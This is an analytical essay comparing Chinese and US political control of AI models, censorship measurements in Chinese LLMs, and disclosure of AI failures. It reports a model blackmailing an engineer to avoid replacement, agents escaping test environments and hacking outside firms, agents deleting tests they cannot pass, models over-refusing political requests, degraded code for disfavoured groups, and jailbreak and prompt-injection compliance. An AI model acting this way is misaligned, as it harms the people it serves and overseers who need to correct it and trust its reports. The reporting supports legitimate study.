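Civil liberties groups are more worried about vagueness. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supports testing models for bias but says that "ideological content" could mean very different things to different people (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*). Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thinks officials could still use the final clause to pressure a vendor, though it gives them less opportunity than the drafts did.

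On the right, libertarians such as those at the Cato Institute don't trust the government to judge neutrality, even when they agree that some models lean left. A later president could use the same contract terms against conservative ideas. This seems the hardest objection for the administration to answer, because officials could use the terms to impose one side's bias just as easily as to remove the other's. Publishing the test questions and results would help, since outsiders could then check whether officials treat the two sides alike.

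The procurement rules have become more defensible as officials have revised them, and the final clause mostly requires accuracy. The hiring question and grant review are harder to defend as ways of removing bias, because officials use both to judge people or proposals by the president's own priorities.

### How the two systems compare

| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Generative services offered to the mainland public | Language models that federal agencies buy, except in national security systems |
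| Political test | Listed forbidden content, with numerical thresholds | Neutrality and accuracy, with no set pass mark |
| Main penalties for companies | No registration, suspension, possible fines or prosecution | Loss of a contract, with capped removal costs |
| Political screening of people | Party committees in universities, branches in many companies | Hiring question, suspended since September 2026 |
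| Court review | Courts can review individual decisions but can't strike down the measures | Courts can suspend federal policies |

The penalty for failing vetting is harsher in China than in the United States. An American company that loses a federal contract can still sell to every other customer, while a Chinese company without registration can't legally offer its chatbot to the public in its home market.

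Court review is also much stronger in the United States, but it is slow and uneven in what it covers. The hiring case took ten months to produce a suspension. In August 2025 the Supreme Court let the National Institutes of Health go ahead with ending hundreds of millions of dollars in grants while a lawsuit continued, reasoning that claims for the money probably belonged in a different court. By the time a scientist wins such a case, they may have had to dismiss their research team. In China, a company can sue over a particular decision, but the courts work under party leadership and can't hear a direct challenge to the regulation behind it.

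Researchers in both countries publish a great deal about AI, and several Chinese companies release their models' weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) for anyone to download. The practical difference between the countries may be small on technical subjects, but it is much larger on political ones. The US Constitution protects an American professor's right to publish a paper showing that a federal agency's model is biased, even if the professor's next grant application fails. A Chinese professor who found that a registered model gave false answers about the Communist Party would have no comparable protection and would need a publisher willing to take the risk.

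## What does an official line do to AI models and AI research?

A developer can make a chatbot keep to an official line either by changing the model or by putting a filter between the model and its users. Users may not notice the difference, but anyone who downloads the model gets everything it has learned without the filter, which stays on the developer's servers.

### Four ways to enforce a line

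A language model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, a stage called pretraining. The developer then fine-tunes it by training it on a much smaller set of examples of how it should behave. Both stages change the model's weights, so either can give it a political line.

| Method | What the developer does | Does it change the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering the training data | Removes forbidden text before training | Yes, by leaving gaps in what it knows |
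| Fine-tuning on approved answers | Trains the model to give the official version | Yes |
| Training refusals | Trains the model to decline certain questions | Yes |
| Filtering questions and answers | Runs separate software that blocks listed words or topics | No |

A model trained without the forbidden information can't give the forbidden answer, but it may make something up. The gaps in its knowledge can be large. For example, a 2024 version of the Chinese requirements ruled out Wikipedia as training data because China blocks it (Ito and Takaguchi, *Exporting Ideologies via AI?*, 2025). Fine-tuning can instead leave the forbidden information in the model and teach the model not to use it.

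Testers can tell whether a model's behaviour comes from training or from an outside filter by running the downloaded weights themselves. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the American security firm CrowdStrike, describes such a test of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. When asked for code for Falun Gong, a religious movement that China bans, R1 refused 45 percent of the time. It often drafted a detailed plan in its reasoning, then replied only that it couldn't help. No outside filter was running, so R1 must have learned in training to refuse.

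Many companies also use filters. In *Censorship's Impact on China's Chatbots*, Yu put political questions to several Chinese models in early 2024, using both the downloadable versions and the companies' websites. DeepSeek's answers followed the party line in both. Alibaba's Qwen and a model from the start-up Baichuan sometimes gave different answers in the two versions, which Yu thought might be due to keyword filters on the websites. On Alibaba's site, Qwen answered a question about the rule of law with nonsense, including the phrase "the rule of Frosty". But Yu found that the best Chinese models were close behind ChatGPT on questions that didn't trigger censorship.

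*R1dacted* (2025) collected 10,030 questions that R1 censors and put them to DeepSeek-V3, an earlier general-purpose model that contributed to R1's training. V3 censored far fewer. This may mean that DeepSeek trained R1 to censor more strictly, but the comparison exaggerates the gap because the list included only questions that R1 had censored.

### Lines that nobody meant to train in

A government can also influence models whose developers do not want to follow its line. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) found 3.1 million documents that shared long passages with news scripted or selected by the Chinese state in the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training models. These documents made up only 1.64 percent of the Chinese part, but the share ranged from 3 to 24 percent among documents that mention political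 leaders and institutions. Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a developer who blocked those sites would fail to remove most of the matches.

Waight and colleagues tested how news scripted by the government affects a model. They took Meta's Llama 2 13B, whose training data had included little Chinese, and trained it further on one of three sets of documents: scripted news, other state-controlled news on the same topics and dates, or ordinary Chinese web text. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave answers in Chinese that were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent if the training had no effect. The other two sets also raised this figure, but by less, so Chinese text in general explains only part of the change.

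Nobody outside the companies can repeat this experiment on commercial models, so Waight and colleagues asked those models the same questions in Chinese and English. Human judges who didn't know which answer was which rated the Chinese one as more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in 75 percent of comparisons, according to the project's website. A further test of 37 countries found the same kind of gap mainly where the press is less free, which is some evidence against other explanations, such as patriotism in Chinese text.

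American models also sometimes follow foreign speech restrictions. *'Multi-part case study on China's media' finds that AI models can't hallucinate* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes tests by Meta's Oversight Board on ten commercial models, most of them American. The models refused 34 percent of requests for political criticism about five countries with restrictive speech laws and 14 percent about five freer countries, even though the testers were in Australia. Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a protest flyer about Xi Jinping and wrote all five about Donald Trump. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none of the political requests, so the problem is evidently avoidable. These results also make American models an imperfect baseline for measuring Chinese censorship.

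### Refusals and false answers

In the most careful comparison so far, *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, mostly 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, Baichuan's model refused to answer 60 percent of the time, DeepSeek's 36 percent, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. The five American models refused less than 3 percent of the time.

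DeepSeek's answers were also completely wrong about 22 percent of the time, compared with 6 to 10 percent for the non-Chinese models. Baichuan's figure was 8 percent, but it answered so few questions that it had fewer chances to be wrong. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons technology. The model may have been trained to give a false answer, or it may have lacked information about Liu and guessed.

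Pan and Xu checked whether politics was the cause. The models were somewhat more open in English than in Chinese, but this difference was much smaller than the one between Chinese and foreign models, which suggests that censored Chinese training text wasn't the only cause. The gap between Chinese and foreign models also shrank on 30 less sensitive questions, which wouldn't be expected if the Chinese models were simply worse. ChatGLM, the most forthcoming Chinese model, was the only one released before the 2023 measures took effect, though its academic origins might also explain its openness. As Pan and Xu acknowledge, their study doesn't prove that regulation caused the censorship, but the results make the other explanations look insufficient.

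The US Commerce Department's testing centre, then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reached a similar conclusion in September 2025. It compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones and found that the DeepSeek models repeated inaccurate or misleading party narratives four times as often, according to Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek*. The rate was still fairly low, at 5 percent of DeepSeek V3.1's English answers and 12 percent of its Chinese ones, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. CAISI works for a government that competes with China, but Pan and Xu's independent results are consistent with its findings.

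Censorship can also affect questions that aren't political. DeepSeek refused to give Pan and Xu travel advice about one section of the Great Wall, possibly because an inscription nearby praises Mao. A researcher who uses a Chinese model to summarise documents might therefore lose information without asking about politics. They might not notice, because a censored model usually still gives a reply.

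### Japanese models built on Qwen

Several Chinese companies publish their models' weights, so other developers can build on them. Ito and Takaguchi counted 19 models that Japanese companies had built from Qwen or DeepSeek by July 2025, usually by training them further on Japanese text. They tested four of the models built on Qwen, along with 17 Chinese models and four versions of Meta's Llama. They used 300 questions from a test set that a Chinese standards institute and Fudan University had written to help companies comply with the rules.

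On average, the Chinese models refused or hedged on 40.7 percent of the questions, the Japanese models on 11.7 percent and the Llama models on 5.8 percent. But rates varied widely among the Japanese and Chinese models. Two of the four Japanese models never refused or hedged, while the other two did so on 11 percent and 35.7 percent of the questions. The Chinese models' rates ranged from zero to 67 percent. One Japanese model responded that Taiwan is an inseparable part of China, and another described the Uyghur independence movement as "illegal, violent and destructive".

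The method has some problems. Ito and Takaguchi searched the answers for phrases such as "I cannot answer", which would miss a fluent answer that repeats the official line. Some of the questions also ask for help with deception, such as using false information to build support for Uyghur independence, and any cautious model might refuse these. One of the Llama models refused or hedged 21.3 percent of the time. The testers asked everything in Chinese, so Japanese users might encounter less of the official line than the testers did.

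A model that never refuses may still have a political slant. In *Guided Intelligence*, Colville, Yang and colleagues tested models from ten companies, including some built on Chinese models, and found none completely free of official Chinese guidance. They describe versions of DeepSeek that had been altered to remove refusals but still steered users towards the official view. The study, funded by a Swedish defence agency, is qualitative and doesn't reliably measure how often this happens. The finding helps explain how Ito and Takaguchi could find two models with no refusals while other researchers say the official line is hard to remove.

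### When people censor themselves

A state that restricts speech can also spoil the data its own AI needs. Eddie Yang, who co-wrote the study of state media, originally called this the "Digital Dictator's Dilemma", in an abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023). A later version, *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, calls it the "authoritarian data problem".

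Suppose a government trains software to spot dangerous social media posts, using past posts that censors have marked as acceptable or dangerous. People who fear punishment don't write what they think, so the training data lacks the most useful examples. When a crisis makes people angry enough to speak openly, they use arguments and phrases that weren't in the training data, and the software misses their posts when the government most wants to catch them.

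*Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (Farrell, 2023) describes how Yang tested this. Yang took 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social media site, and scored them with a real political sensitivity model from a Chinese company. He found that AI became less accurate at censorship as repression increased, especially during political crises. Adding more Weibo posts hardly helped, because they had the same gaps. Adding Chinese-language posts from Twitter, which the Chinese government didn't censor, improved accuracy significantly.

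So a censoring state can make up for some of the damage by using data from countries that don't censor. This only partly works, because Chinese speakers on Twitter don't necessarily say what people in China would say if they were free to. The problem makes automated censorship tools less accurate but not useless, since Chinese platforms use them widely (Carnegie Endowment, 2026).

Yang's argument applies to AI that has to judge what people think, which could include a model that advises officials on how the public would react to a policy. The argument applies much less to programming or mathematics. People rarely censor their opinions about sorting algorithms, and a developer can check the answer by running the code.

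### Did political words make code less secure?

In its main experiment, CrowdStrike tested whether a political line can affect a technical task. The testers gave R1 and several other models 50 programming tasks that raise security issues, such as handling passwords or database searches. They told each model that it was writing code for a particular kind of customer, such as a financial institution or a company based in Taiwan. They used 121 versions of this description, including one that mentioned no customer, and ran each combination of task and description five times, for 30,250 answers per model. Another language model graded the security of the code, and its grades matched a human expert's on 91 percent of a sample of 85 answers.

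When the prompt did not describe the customer, 19 percent of R1's answers had security flaws, close to the 16 percent Lawfare reports for a Western open-weight model. The figure rose to 27.2 percent when the prompt described the customer as an industrial control system based in Tibet, although the location was irrelevant to the tasks.

That comparison is weaker evidence than it looks. CrowdStrike collected 250 answers for each description, so 27.2 percent means 68 flawed answers, about 20 more than the baseline. If the answers are independent, the difference is about 2.2 standard errors. Across 120 such comparisons, chance alone would produce one or two increases that large. CrowdStrike also found significantly less secure code when the descriptions mentioned Tibet, Uyghurs or Falun Gong, which is better evidence because each term appeared in several descriptions.

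In *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, gersonkroiz and a colleague tried several ways to reproduce CrowdStrike's result, and none worked. But in one of their tests, 85 percent of R1's code counted as vulnerable before they added any political words. That left little room for an increase, and suggests that their tasks or grading differed from CrowdStrike's. They also noted that they had no background in security and that CrowdStrike had left out many details of its method. Their failure is a good reason to be less confident in the original result, but doesn't refute it.

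A less political explanation is that R1 may do worse work for any customer it associates with wrongdoing. In an earlier account of the tests, Tom's Hardware reported that code for the militant group Islamic State had nearly twice as many flaws. Politics could still influence which customers R1 treats this way. Most people outside China wouldn't put Tibet in the same category as Islamic State, and Western models almost always agreed to write code for Falun Gong.

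CAISI found larger security problems unrelated to political words. Attackers try to hijack AI agents by hiding instructions in the material the agents read. NIST reported that agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model followed such instructions 12 times as often as the American models. The same model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, compared with 8 percent for the American models. DeepSeek may have put less effort into this kind of security, whether or not political compliance took some of its time. The content rules probably don't make such weaknesses inevitable, since CAISI later found that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu, may resist these attacks better than other Chinese open-weight models.

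### Does training in falsehoods spread?

CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write bad code for Tibetans. It suggests that R1 may have learned to associate certain groups with negative things, and that this affected its code too. If so, R1 was misaligned in these cases, because its code got worse in a way that DeepSeek hadn't intended.

CrowdStrike compares this with emergent misalignment, in which training a model to behave badly in one narrow way makes it behave badly in others. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the model then gave disturbing answers about 20 percent of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. The effect disappeared when the user in the training examples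 asked for insecure code for a computer security class, even though the code was the same.

This suggests that a model learns from the apparent purpose of its training examples. A model trained to deceive users may become less honest in general, while one trained to follow a known restriction may not. Betley and colleagues didn't study political lines, so applying the result to them is an inference. It suggests that a state would take less risk by training a model to say openly that it can't discuss Liu Xiaobo, which deceives no one about him, than by training it to lie.

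Other research suggests that such training may have only narrow effects. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (May 2026) trained older versions of Anthropic's Claude on cases much like those in a test of misbehaviour. The models' scores on that test improved, but their results in separate audits didn't. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas, or on documents about how Claude should act and why, carried over better. Jack Lindsey (December 2026) wrote in Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

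These studies concern training a model to behave well, so applying them to training in a political line is also an inference. By analogy, training a model on a bank of sensitive questions may change little besides its answers to similar questions, while training it on long explanations of why the party is right might change it more broadly. The study of state media offers some support, because extra pretraining on Chinese news articles also made answers in other languages more favourable to the Chinese government, but it shows only that political training material affected other political answers.

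Researchers could settle much of this by training one copy of a model on official falsehoods and another on true answers to the same questions, then comparing how often each cheats on programming tasks or lies about unrelated subjects. Until someone does, a political line seems most likely to affect mainly political answers, with some spillover to tasks that mention a disfavoured group. The evidence is too thin to rule out a broader effect.

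### Why China trails by months

Chinese companies make the best open-weight models, but these still trail the best American models. In April 2026, CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. GLM-5.2, released that June, was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. CAISI judged its overall ability equal to that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier.

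If content rules were the main reason for this gap, Chinese models should be weakest on politics and history and closer to the frontier in programming. They do struggle with politics, but CAISI's 2025 comparison of DeepSeek with American models found some of the largest gaps in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the rules should matter least. Chinese companies also lead Western makers of open-weight models, who don't face these rules. This lead somewhat overstates their position, because the strongest American companies keep their best models closed. Still, about 17 months after the rules took effect, DeepSeek released R1, which Pan and Xu describe as matching the most advanced American models.

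A shortage of chips explains the gap better, because training and running a model both take a lot of computing. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in November 2026 that one of China's largest AI data centres had only about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee (*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*). Comparing two sites doesn't measure the national difference, but it shows how far apart the biggest projects are. It is surprising that China is only months behind with such a disadvantage.

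Talent helps explain why China isn't further behind. MacroPolo's *Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* estimated that 47 percent of the top AI researchers in 2022 had earned their first degree in China, but only 28 percent worked there. Some of those who left may have wanted more political freedom, but higher pay and American graduate schools would also have attracted them.

Distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, also narrows the gap. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have caught up, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several (*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, November 2026). If distillation matters a lot, China's results partly depend on work done in a country with fewer restrictions, much as Yang's censorship software improved with posts from Twitter.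 The gap would then understate what China would lose by relying only on its own data and models.

Repression can also help an AI industry by giving it a large customer. In *AI-tocracy*, the economists Beraja, Kao, Yuchtman and David Yang matched Chinese facial recognition companies with government contracts and found that local unrest led police and other agencies to buy more of this technology, and that the purchases reduced later unrest. The companies produced about 49 percent more software products in the two years after winning a contract than before it, including products for commercial customers. ScienceBlog quotes the economists' conclusion that the regime's investment in political control "stimulates further frontier innovation".

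This is good evidence that an authoritarian government can promote AI, but it concerns surveillance purchases, not political vetting. A democracy could have a similar effect by buying medical software. Facial recognition also largely avoids the data problem that Eddie Yang describes, because people can't hide their faces from a street camera as easily as they can keep their opinions to themselves.

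## Are AI failures reported less candidly under political pressure?

Some of the evidence on how Chinese models misbehave comes from the US Commerce Department's small testing centre. In June 2026, White House officials reportedly told the centre to stop publishing its evaluations. The reason may have been political, but secrecy or a staff shortage could also explain the order. AI companies know far more about their models' failures than any government does, and they have their own reasons not to disclose them.

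### Three names and no director

The Commerce Department set up the centre as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, at President Joe Biden's direction. Leading companies voluntarily agreed to share details of their models with it. In February 2025, after reports of coming staff cuts, an advocate quoted by Fortune (2025) warned that the cuts would severely weaken the government's ability to research AI safety. That June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Lutnick complained at the time that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", according to Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*.

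In April 2026 the department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run the centre. According to a Washington Post report quoted in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026), Burns started on a Monday and the White House forced him out that Thursday. The report's anonymous sources said officials were concerned about his past work at Anthropic, which was in a bitter dispute with the administration. A Commerce Department official, by contrast, thanked Burns and told Mitchell that the department had decided to go in a different direction while Burns was still completing the hiring formalities.

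Whether this was political value vetting depends on why Burns's old job mattered to the officials. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for "any lawful purpose", and the Pentagon had declared the company a supply chain risk. If officials assumed that Burns shared Anthropic's views, they vetted him politically, with less evidence of his views than an answer to the federal hiring question would have given them. They may also have worried about a conflict of interest, since Burns would have been testing his former employer's products. But Burns could have stayed out of decisions about Anthropic, and the centre already employed a former head of alignment work at OpenAI, Paul Christiano, as its head of AI safety. Political screening seems the more likely explanation, though the evidence for it comes from anonymous sources.

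The department then appointed Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in the first Trump administration. Axios' *Trump AI security agency head resigns* (2026) reported on 20 July that Fall had resigned after three months. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* counted him as the third testing chief to leave in about a year, and reported that the department thought it could name a permanent director within weeks. In November the centre still had no permanent director, and Arvind Raman, who directs its parent body, NIST, was also its acting head.

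By then the centre had its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). On 8 November the Associated Press reported that the White House had recently asked CAISSI officials to report informally to one of its own offices. The story, which ABC News carried as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), relies on two former officials who wanted to protect current staff from repercussions. Some critics feared that the White House would alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president might get the centre more attention and money.

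### What stopped in June

Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises a Wall Street Journal report of 9 June, which cited unnamed sources. According to that report, administration officials, including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, told the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government carried out a new executive order on AI security. The centre could still test models and share results inside the government.

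On 26 June, Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to Cairncross and the president's science adviser. He praised the centre for exposing security flaws in DeepSeek's models and asked the White House to let it publish its research "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He mentioned reports of the halt without confirming them. The Associated Press later stated as fact that the centre had stopped publishing its research, and said that Congress began asking why in August. There is stronger evidence that the halt happened than there is about who ordered it.

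The centre did not go completely silent. The table lists what it or NIST has put out since September, including work with partners.

| Date in 2026 | Publication | Findings about how models behave? |
|---|---|---|
| October | Voluntary practices for handling incidents, with two security agencies | No |
| 28 October | DualChem, a chemistry test developed with the company Scale AI | Yes, for about 30 models, released by Scale |
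| 2 November | NIST report on a workshop about managing AI incidents | No |
| 24 November | Draft guidance on measuring "uplift", the help a model adds to what a user could do alone | No |

The last item, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), is open for public comment until 22 February. It is useful work, and officials evidently still let the centre explain how to test a model, but they seem much less willing to let it announce what its own tests found. DualChem is a partial exception. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that models usually answered questions even when they had recognised that the answer could help someone do harm. But the public learned this from a private company, which isn't bound by an instruction to a government office.

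### Politics, secrecy or shortage?

If the Journal's sources are right, political officials made the decision, but it is harder to show that they wanted to protect an official line. Both evaluations that Budd cited found weaknesses in DeepSeek's models, and an administration competing with China would presumably like people to read about those. If it cared only about its message, it would have exempted such reports. It may have exempted some, since the centre's findings on GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June, are also public. A list of the centre's finished but unpublished reports would help to settle this. If most of them concern American models, the White House may be protecting American companies or hiding American capabilities from rivals, and neither motive requires anyone to hold particular political values.

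A later change at the Commerce Department is more concerning. On 19 August it issued a new scientific integrity policy that omitted its earlier commitments to protect data from suppression, delay or alteration, according to a letter to Lutnick from the Senate Banking Committee (2026). The letter is mainly about economic and census statistics. In October the Office of Senator Wyden (2026) listed NIST among the department's scientific bodies that the public relies on for unbiased data, and asked why the department had removed the ban on political interference. The new policy can't have caused a halt that began in June, but a scientist at the centre now has a weaker rule to cite if an official tells them to suppress a result.

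Secrecy fits the timing better. Trump signed the security order on 2 June, a week before the Journal's story. The order directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to build a classified process for measuring how well advanced models can carry out cyberattacks. It let the NSA's director decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers. Limiting what is shared has a real security benefit, because a report explaining exactly how a model broke into a power company's network could help someone repeat the attack.

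But the classified process covers cyber capability, which is only part of what the centre tests. Publishing how often an agent deletes the tests it can't pass would not help an attacker. The administration has kept its rules secret as well as its results. In August it finalised a voluntary framework for testing models before release, but it still hadn't published the framework when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* came out on 10 September. After a lawsuit, the government gave the nonprofit Protect Democracy 132 pages of records, which Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, judged to reveal the framework only "very partly". Cairncross's office then declined to produce key documents despite an agreement it had made in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on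 AI Testing Framework*. Some details of a testing framework may be sensitive, but it is hard to see why all the main rules would be.

Rivalry between offices may also explain some of this. The Journal's sources described the order as a victory for Cairncross and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and said some officials thought the order gave a new group work that the centre was already doing. An office that has just won control of testing has a bureaucratic reason to stop a rival from announcing results.

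A shortage of staff and money is the weakest explanation for the halt, though it does limit how many models the centre can test and how closely. The Associated Press puts the centre's budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts this year's funding at about $15 million, because it adds half of a $10 million loan spread over two years, and says the UK's AI Security Institute has almost six times the money and more than three times the staff. Both comparisons imply a British budget of $80 million to $90 million. But the US centre was publishing evaluations as recently as May, and Transformer's sources said that it was still testing models after the halt. Writing up a finished test costs much less than running one, so a lack of money would probably reduce publication gradually rather than stop it in one week.

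A shortage of money better explains why the centre has so few publicly visible findings. OpenAI's published safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models each list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found, but none that CAISI found. (CAISI may have found some that it could report only in private.) Transformer argues that the centre also lacks authority, because nobody in the government or at the companies has to listen to it, and that its tests had little influence on the biggest decision about AI models that summer.

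Officials most likely used a genuine security concern to take control of testing, then kept more secret than that concern required. This is political control over what the centre publishes, but it isn't yet evidence that anyone suppressed a result because it contradicted an approved belief. No source describes an official changing a finding. Congress could find out more, but it has had trouble getting answers. In October, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) described a continuing push for information about the testing rules. Two weeks later, *Lofgren Requests Answers to Outstanding Oversight Requests* (House Committee on Science, Space and Technology, 2026) showed that the committee's senior Democrat was still waiting for Lutnick to answer earlier requests.

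### What the companies admit

Most of what the public knows about dangerous behaviour in AI models comes from their developers. A system card is a document that a developer publishes with a new model to describe its tests and their results. Some are frank about failures. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4, published in May 2025, reported that the model tried to blackmail an engineer in 84 percent of runs of a fictional scenario in which he planned to replace it. No law required Anthropic to run that test, and newspapers around the world reported the result.

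The developer still decides what goes into the card. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that safety claims about AI rest entirely on tests that companies run themselves or buy from firms they have chosen. This is slightly overstated, since the American cards include findings from the British institute, but a reader usually cannot tell which unwelcome results a company left out.

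In the summer of 2026, the public learned that systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had each hacked other organisations' computers during tests. The news stories linked in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (Taylor, 2026) show different degrees of candour. Anthropic announced that its Claude models had accessed three companies. OpenAI had also disclosed an incident, but unnamed sources told Reuters that its agent had compromised an account at a second technology firm. Meta's case became public through a report in The Information. Three companies are too few to tell us much about why one was more open than another, but reporters did find things that the companies had not voluntarily disclosed.

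In October, the government published its own advice on such cases, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026). It defines a control incident as one in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's limits or oversight, and a near-miss as an event that could easily have become an incident but did not. All ten of its practices are voluntary, including the last two, which are to notify the government and to share information publicly.

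The definition excludes actions that an attacker told the agent to take. It covers an agent that breaks into another company's computers on its own initiative, but not a chatbot that a user tricks into writing an attack program. The most severe government action of 2026 against an American AI company concerned a failure of the excluded kind.

### The order that took Claude offline

In the second week of June, Andy Jassy, the head of Amazon, told the administration that researchers had found a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's most powerful models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. On 12 June the government imposed export controls that barred Anthropic from giving foreigners access. Anthropic said it could comply only by cutting off everyone. The reporter Amrith Ramkumar told Sy and Hudgins of PBS that this was the first known case of the government in effect telling a leading AI company to switch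 off its models over safety concerns.

Officials and the company disagreed about almost everything else. An official said in Axios' *They screwed us* that Anthropic had known someone could get around the safeguards and had released the model anyway. Anthropic said the government had explicitly approved the release. Many cybersecurity experts who saw Amazon's findings thought that other models could do similar things and that the government had overreacted. Officials later pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access.

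Anthropic was not punished for its own disclosure, since the warning came from Amazon. But other developers could still conclude that an outside researcher can get a product withdrawn within about a day. That would give them a strong reason to find such faults first, which is good, but an equally strong reason to keep outside researchers away from their models.

Personal and political relations also seem to have affected the outcome. One source close to the administration's thinking told Axios that, if perfect safeguards proved impossible, the answer might be an "attitude fix". Officials were annoyed that Anthropic had dismissed Amazon's report and had brought in an expert they regarded as a "radical Democrat". If the penalty for a fault depends partly on whether officials like the company, a company they dislike risks more by admitting one. This is close to political vetting, although it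 tests deference to officials more than agreement with their political doctrine.

However, a White House official said the earlier Pentagon dispute had nothing to do with the order, and Transformer reports that the administration also delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. So officials did not single out Anthropic for scrutiny, even if they treated it more harshly.

### A penalty needs no politics to discourage candour

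The European case has no obvious connection to political values. On 4 December 2026 Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026) said that the Commission had already asked both companies how they contain and test their models. Some lawyers argue that the EU's AI Act doesn't cover such testing because it exempts research.

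The Commission has good reason to investigate, since the agents broke into the systems of organisations that had not agreed to take part in any test. But the investigations could make the next company less willing to disclose a breach. Since August the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is higher. If a company expects a fine of 1 percent for a breach it reports, and the full 3 percent for one it hides and the Commission discovers, hiding the breach gives it a lower expected fine whenever the chance of discovery is below one in three. Cutting the fine for a reported breach to 0.3 percent would lower that threshold to one in ten.

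This leaves out lawsuits, lost customers, employees who might talk, and managers who would report a breach because it is the right thing to do. It also leaves out the main benefit of fines, that they make companies take more care. A state can keep most of that benefit and still get reports if it punishes concealment much more heavily than the failure itself, or protects the reports, as American aviation does. California took a step in this direction with a law, in effect since January 2026, that requires large developers to report critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days, and protects some employees who raise concerns.

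Political vetting adds a risk that a company can't reduce by improving its product. Under an ordinary safety law, the penalty depends on what the system did and how much harm followed. If officials also judge loyalty, the penalty also depends on whom the report embarrasses, so a company could be punished more for a trivial fault that shows a minister was wrong than for a serious one.

### What Chinese developers publish

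On average, Chinese companies publish less about their models' misbehaviour than the most open American companies, as would be expected if political vetting made developers secretive about every kind of failure. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, graded eight developers in its *AI Safety Index* of winter 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+, while the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) got a D or lower. But so did the American companies xAI and Meta. The index also gives credit for published documents, so a company that tests carefully and says nothing gets a bad grade.

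Z.ai is a clearer case of a broken promise. At an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, it and other companies promised to publish a framework for managing severe risks, but a year later it had not published one. Several American companies had published theirs by then, although some of these frameworks commit the companies to very little.

The developers' own papers show some candor. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, published in *Nature* in September 2025, includes a safety assessment of DeepSeek's R1 model. DeepSeek rated R1 without its outside filter as only moderately safe, about level with OpenAI's older GPT-4o. It warned that users who got around R1's safeguards could obtain dangerous material, such as plans for making explosives, and that R1's reasoning ability could make those plans more workable. DeepSeek expanded its account of safety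 after comments from the journal's reviewers, which suggests that it had been silent earlier partly because nobody had asked.

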